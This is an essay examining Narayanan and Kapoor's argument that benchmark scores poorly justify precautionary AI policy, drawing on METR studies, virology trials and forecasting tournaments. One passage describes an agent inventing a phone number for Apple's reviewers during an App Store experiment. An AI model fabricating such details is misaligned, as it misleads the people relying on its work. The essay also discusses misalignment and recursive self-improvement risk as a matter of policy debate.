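# Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing precautionary AI policy on benchmark results

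## Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they announce a new AI system. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, who was a doctoral student there when they did most of this work, think some researchers and officials are wrong to treat rising scores as a reason to restrict AI before it does serious harm. They set out their views in a book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), in a newsletter that at first had the same name, and in a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

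Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A precautionary policy restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has shown the harm. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which it has to build up beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. That preference is separate from their view of benchmarks, since someone could think that test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness and still want to license developers.

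### What the book contains

Most of the case against benchmarks is in the essay and the newsletter. In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize predictive AI, software that forecasts what an individual will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They say generative AI (chatbots and image generators) has made real progress, though they consider the products immature and unreliable. They discuss benchmarks as a source of hype. According to the summary in LLRX's *Recognizing And Dealing With AI Snake Oil* (2025), they argue that pressure to publish tempts researchers to overstate findings or game the tests. This criticism is about researchers' conduct and would not apply to an honestly run benchmark.

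The book's fifth chapter takes up existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recounts the chapter in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in Understanding AI. The argument he describes starts with the history of computing. General-purpose computers meant people no longer had to build a new machine for each task, machine learning meant they no longer had to write a new program, and language models meant they no longer had to collect new training data. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a ladder of generality and say nobody knows how many rungs remain. They regard artificial general intelligence as a "serious long-term possibility", but they doubt that recursive self-improvement (AI designing better AI, which designs better AI in turn) would bring a sudden jump, because programmers have been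 automating their own work since the first compilers. Much of the knowledge a more capable system would need is also tacit, or comes only from slow experiments on people, such as drug trials. They conclude that governments should defend against specific threats, for instance by regulating the laboratory supplies needed to engineer a virus.

### From a score to an effect on the world

Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument about measurement in the essay, where they divide what people loosely call AI progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan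 uses an AI code editor as an example of the product stage and people making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

A benchmark score measures a method. It can rise steeply while later stages, such as product development, barely advance, because each stage has its own limit on how fast it can progress. Products run into what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does consistently. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, gathering data and driving better, but the loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round.

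A sepsis-detection tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals is a more direct example of a test result that did not carry over to real use. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians a flood of false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so the inputs used in testing partly revealed the answer.

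Adoption and diffusion are slow for other reasons. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The gains from electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to appear in productivity statistics, after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. The survey behind the AI figures is now old for such a new technology. Electrification better supports the general claim, although past technologies cannot establish how quickly a new one will spread.

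Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. A high score therefore may not show which jobs AI will change next. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a correct label. Preparing a legal filing is hard to score because competent lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating filings would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in software, where self-contained coding problems are easy to score but maintaining a real product is hard to score.

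They offer this as a pattern they have noticed, without quantifying it. Other evidence at least confirms that benchmark designers often neglect validity. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of language-model benchmarks, found that only about half came with a justification that they measured what they should, and that 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams. Weak tests also tend to stay in use. Narayanan told The Markup for its 2024 article *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* that people find it hard to switch away from a benchmark once it is widely used.

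AI has improved a great deal since the essay appeared, and Narayanan and Kapoor have adjusted their claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) grant that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they now describe a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. This position is narrower and more defensible than the essay's remark that AI's effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest".

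### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The model scored 297 out of 400, which ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* noted is well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

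The percentile proved unreliable. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, noted that the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. A chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois does give a figure near the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with July candidates, using another Illinois chart, and with first-time candidates, using a bell curve estimated from national data. Martínez then used only the part of that curve above the pass mark to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates who passed.

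| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Elsewhere in the paper, Martínez gives the whole-exam percentile among candidates who passed as 48th, not 45th. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how graders had marked the essays, so the essay column is the least reliable. These problems don't change the passing result.

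Narayanan and Kapoor had a different worry, that GPT-4 might have seen the test questions during training. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they reported that the programmer Horace He had tested GPT-4 on problems from the coding competition website Codeforces. It solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the model on problems from that year and found that it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. OpenAI had checked for overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question, a method that would miss a question with the names and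 numbers changed.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised old coding problems, but not that it had memorised the bar exam. OpenAI's Codeforces result came from recent problems, on which GPT-4 did badly, so memorisation had not inflated even that score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the post that the bar exam was probably a new one, which fits with the ABA Journal's report that the researchers used the July 2022 exam, ten months after the training data ended. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the coding result but said of the legal and medical tests, "we can't be sure."

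Their case about law therefore depends on construct validity, where it is much stronger. A bar exam works tolerably well for people because someone who can answer the questions has usually had to learn reasoning that carries over to practice. A language model may get by with something shallower because its enormous training text contains many similar questions. The exam also rewards recall of legal rules, at which language models excel. It leaves out much of what lawyers are paid for, such as choosing a strategy for a client or interpreting a new judicial decision that hardly anyone has written about. Martínez adds that the Uniform Bar Exam does not cover the law of any particular American state. The essays come closest to daily legal work, and Martínez said in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that GPT-4 struggled with them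 in particular.

A newer model that wrote flawless essays would resolve the complaint about the percentile but not the one about validity. Similarly, a poor exam score would not show that a model is useless to lawyers. To learn whether a model is useful, researchers have to compare professionals working with and without it, as they do in uplift studies.

### From usefulness to danger

Narayanan and Kapoor extend their criticism from tests of professional work, such as law, to safety tests, using persuasion as their example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They then discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which researchers had language models try to persuade volunteers. In some tests the volunteers gave up nothing,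 because the researchers only asked at the end whether they believed a claim. In others they gave up little, such as a £20 bonus donated to charity, and people often make such donations without any persuasion from AI. The researchers said that they were measuring what a model can do, not running a social science experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor object to readers who treat such results as if they had safety implications.

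The objection applies less to failed tests than to passed ones. A model that can persuade someone to hand over £20 may still be unable to talk anyone into a dangerous act, so passing is poor evidence of danger. But a model that can't even get the £20 is unlikely to be a master manipulator, so a developer can reasonably use cheap tests to rule out a danger until models start to pass them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a broader argument based on diffusion. They hold that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. The speed of progress in methods is therefore, in their words, "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". If they are right, rapid improvement on benchmarks gives governments little reason to hurry.

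Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged a limit to this argument. In a May 2026 post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. For deliberate misuse they rely instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, because slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not affect that balance.

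### Alexander's reply and the problem of self-improvement

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized the diffusion argument in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The same group is behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, but that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any institution deciding on it.

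Alexander is most concerned with adoption by governments, armed forces and above all AI companies. The companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models in their own work. If those models speed up research on the next ones, capabilities could advance far while the rest of the economy is still rewriting its procedures. A sufficiently capable system could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, so slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

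Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, declined to answer point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly not addressed their argument. On adoption, they replied that "deployment is not diffusion," because a company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people who then ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

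These numbers are a good answer about doctors but don't apply to AI companies. For the companies, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that the main limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI system, so better technical design cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. The argument is persuasive wherever a new system needs someone's permission before it can do anything. It is less persuasive for a system that acts without permission, or for an army, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI.

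In a footnote to the same post, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Alexander had called self-improvement the key point of disagreement and complained that the essay barely discussed it. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues made how to measure progress towards self-improvement the first question on the research agenda of their new non-profit, STABL.

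## Studies that compare test scores with real work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produced the measure people most often cite when they argue that AI is advancing fast. It has also run several of the studies that best support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such measures.

### METR's time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act over many steps, attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results.

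This curve gives a model's chance of completing a task as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time the task takes people. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The chance is one half when t equals h, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take people three hours or less.

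GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

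In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It puts the doubling time before the update at four months, compared with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had estimated.

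The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early growth less impressive, but it matters less for recent models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

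METR acknowledges that none of this establishes how useful an AI with a 12-hour time horizon would be to an employer. Its tasks are self-contained, mostly concern software, and can be scored by a computer. Its human testers start each task without prior context, so their completion times resemble those of a new hire rather than someone who knows the project. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

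### Programmers with and without AI

METR's best-known trial tested directly whether AI is useful in real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%).

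The result is strong but covers a narrow group of programmers. They worked on large projects with demanding standards and already knew them well, which left AI less to contribute. The result also gives reason to be cautious about surveys, because programmers who had just used the tools for months were wrong about whether they had saved time.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that AI saved time, but the evidence is much weaker. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR also had trouble getting a fair sample, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI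 helped most, so the true saving was probably larger. The 19% slowdown in the first trial is out of date as evidence about current tools.

METR has since avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning the model. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. A script's running time is also about as easy to score as anything in a benchmark.

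### Passing the tests and doing the job

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent's solution counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 solutions by AI agents, and concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

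The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written solutions that the projects had originally accepted, so METR had to adjust the figure. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, and many of their rejected solutions may have been one round of comments away from acceptance. However, a benchmark score does not account for the work of writing those comments.

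Narayanan and Kapoor measured their capability-reliability gap more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a preprint written with Stephan Rabanser and others. It breaks reliability into four parts: whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes to the task, whether its failures are predictable, and how bad its errors are. All four matter to a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but average accuracy doesn't measure any of them. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

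METR has a partial answer. Its horizons at 80% success have grown at a very similar rate to those at 50%, and it expects the same at higher levels, which would mean that high reliability comes later but does come. METR has not measured horizons at 99%, however, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Rabanser's preprint also relies on benchmark tasks, so it can show that accuracy is a poor summary of test performance, but not how often agents fail at work.

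### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

The difference between answering questions about a task and doing it matters most in biology, where developers use test scores to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues set difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

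Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested whether such knowledge helps people do real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

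Using an AI that scored in the expert range on a test did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, which strongly illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about construct validity. The trial gives much weaker support to the claim that AI does not help. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubled the success rate.

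The trial also cannot show what later models do, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. It has little bearing on trained biologists, who would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. An average over 153 volunteers also reveals little about the most able or determined person among them, who would worry a government most. The null result is a good reason to distrust a virology score as a measure of danger, but it is weak evidence of safety.

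### When benchmarks understate ability

The 2025 essay mostly treated benchmarks as overstating AI ability. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that benchmarks can also understate it. Benchmarks overstate ability because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. They understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. Benchmark designers also need hundreds of runs to get an average, so they can't let an agent spend $20,000 on one hard problem or have a person step in whenever it gets stuck.

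In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons.

Kapoor and colleagues propose adding what they call open-world evaluations to benchmark testing. In these, researchers give an agent one long, messy task in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles, and read the records closely to see what it did. They set up a project called CRUX, with 17 researchers from universities, companies and elsewhere, to run these evaluations regularly.

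In the first, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill out Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

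The agent made two errors. It lost track of login details the researchers had already given it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers discovered only when they went through the records. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. The researchers stepped in four other times, but attributed these to Apple's rules or their own setup. They had also spent eight hours of staff time on preparation, but a spammer would need to do this only once, so they warned Apple a month before publishing.

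A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the test also didn't show how the agent would have handled one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to reproduce and useless for ranking models. They want to use them as early warnings, so that institutions can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and common. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) reported in May that the project had completed several experiments, but described only the app experiment.

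### How large the gap is

Narayanan and Kapoor's most prominent opponents, the *AI 2027* authors, agree with them that benchmark scores run ahead of real-world usefulness, but the two sides disagree about how far. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who wrote the first draft. The *AI 2027* authors regard two of METR's test suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. RE-Bench consists of research-engineering problems in machine learning, while HCAST covers a wider range of software tasks. Their view is reasonable, because much AI research is programming aimed at improving a measurable result.

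AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the tidier tasks in METR's original suite. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, breaks the results down by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

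The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap between test scores and real work. Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into the METR horizon it implies. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

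Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam compares real work with an extrapolation from an index, not with horizons METR measured, and some of the tasks that employees give agents may be impossible. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, yet complete nearly half of those lasting two to four hours. Success rates in real work seem to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a comparison at 50% would give a much smaller gap. Even so, the corrections would have to be very large to eliminate a factor of 33.

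A higher score on the index does not guarantee acceptable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own ranking, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The best evidence for the *AI 2027* side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If so, agents that fail at plenty of real tasks are already useful enough to speed up the development of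 their successors. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The doubling also appears in the Epoch index, so anyone who doubts that benchmarks track real ability will doubt the measure of acceleration too.

### The joint forecasts after a year

The Asterisk essay's six authors all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it could do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark that the leading companies were then reporting, including the ARC-AGI series, puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

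That forecast is coming true, if anything sooner than predicted. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had declared the usual way of building reasoning tests obsolete. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. The difference of about 30 points came from the setup, which supports what Kapoor and colleagues had written about incidental failures lowering scores.

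The authors did worse on science. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but results contradicted this within about a year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the early work, so the discovery was arguably not independent. That objection is weaker for the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in December.

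Both sides got this wrong, but the mistake is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast than for their account of benchmarks. They expect AI to excel at work like mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof and a company can train models against the checker. But the proofs do refute any suggestion that checkable tasks must be shallow or unimportant.

Progress has been slower on tasks that can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said this was not surprising. But METR rated the test designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

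## Forecasts, and acting before there is evidence of harm

Benchmarks and trials measure existing AI systems, but the case for restricting AI often rests on forecasts about later ones, including estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates, because nobody can justify a particular number to someone who doubts it and a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. They do not object to academics publishing the estimates or companies using them, and they largely agree that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events.

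### Where a probability comes from

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of estimate inductive. Someone has to choose the class, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these includes anyone building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one.

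A deductive estimate comes from a precise model of how an event would happen. Estimates of asteroid risk combine deduction with induction from past events. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and because they understand how frequency falls with size, they can extrapolate to huge impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable model for AI risk. Some researchers forecast AI progress by assuming that AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right about computation, they still would not know whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

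That leaves personal judgement, which varies greatly from person to person. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

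Participants had strong reasons to persuade each other, but according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Lead author Ezra Karger said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

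Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't show whose judgement to trust about events this rare. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But very rare events are a small share of everything the two forecast, and each exaggeration worsens the second forecaster's score only slightly. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts. With a minimum of 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score or a trillion under the Brier score.

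These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions they get outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same thousand questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, the better forecaster would get the better logarithmic score about nine times in ten. The harder problem is that nobody has a thousand questions that resemble human extinction. The argument about track records therefore also depends on the lack of a reference class.

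Narayanan and Kapoor also said that anyone who did use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice has held up poorly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, organisers graded the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but AI progress had surprised the superforecasters much more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% for the experts.

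This does not show that the experts are right about extinction, because the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. That finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim.

### What a tenfold difference does to a decision

The size of the disagreement matters because of how economists weigh costs against uncertain benefits. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $50 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. All these figures are illustrative. If p is the chance of the catastrophe without the restriction, the restriction is worth its cost when

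½ × p × $10 trillion > $50 billion.

If p is 3%, the restriction prevents an expected $150 billion of damage, three times its cost. If p is 0.3%, it prevents an expected $15 billion, less than a third of its cost. The restriction breaks even at 1%, and the estimates of the tournament's median expert and median superforecaster fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

The estimates of the catastrophe's size and the restriction's effect are also weak points. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, the break-even point would fall to 0.001%, and either group's median forecast would justify the restriction. Some people include the loss of every future human life in the harm of extinction, which makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. The assumption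 that the restriction halves the risk is also a guess. If the restriction increased the risk, no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

The example also shows when a rough probability is good enough. A cheap measure might have a break-even point below every serious estimate, and then a government doesn't need to decide who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk". Their objection is strongest against expensive measures, for which the decision depends on whose forecast the government uses.

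### Asteroids, nuclear war and COVID-19

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and research could find out. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk. Early that year, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense. If an analyst puts its chance in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to remove that unpredictability. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

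Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project reply, calls the category incoherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put either risk at 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to argue about base rates and how far to depart from them. Alexander thinks AI is only a harder case of the same problem.

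Disagreement about the size of a risk does not make the category incoherent. Nobody seriously thinks the risk of nuclear war is zero, because nuclear weapons exist and a country has used them in war, but some informed people do think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. Still, the category gives Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less support than it needs. Astronomers resolved the doubt about YR4 several years before the possible impact. If they had expected to remain unsure until 2031, a 2% chance would have been a good reason to start building something to deflect it. The right policy depends on whether the doubt will be resolved in time, and nobody knows whether it will be for AI.

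Alexander's second objection is that, even if the distinction holds, setting speculative risks aside leads to disaster. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate about COVID-19. One extrapolated from the virus's rapid growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that the world usually does not change very fast, and that the forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well elsewhere. Alexander argues that governments should have acted on their best guess, because certainty might come too late. He also argues that people who demand proof end up treating deep uncertainty as safety.

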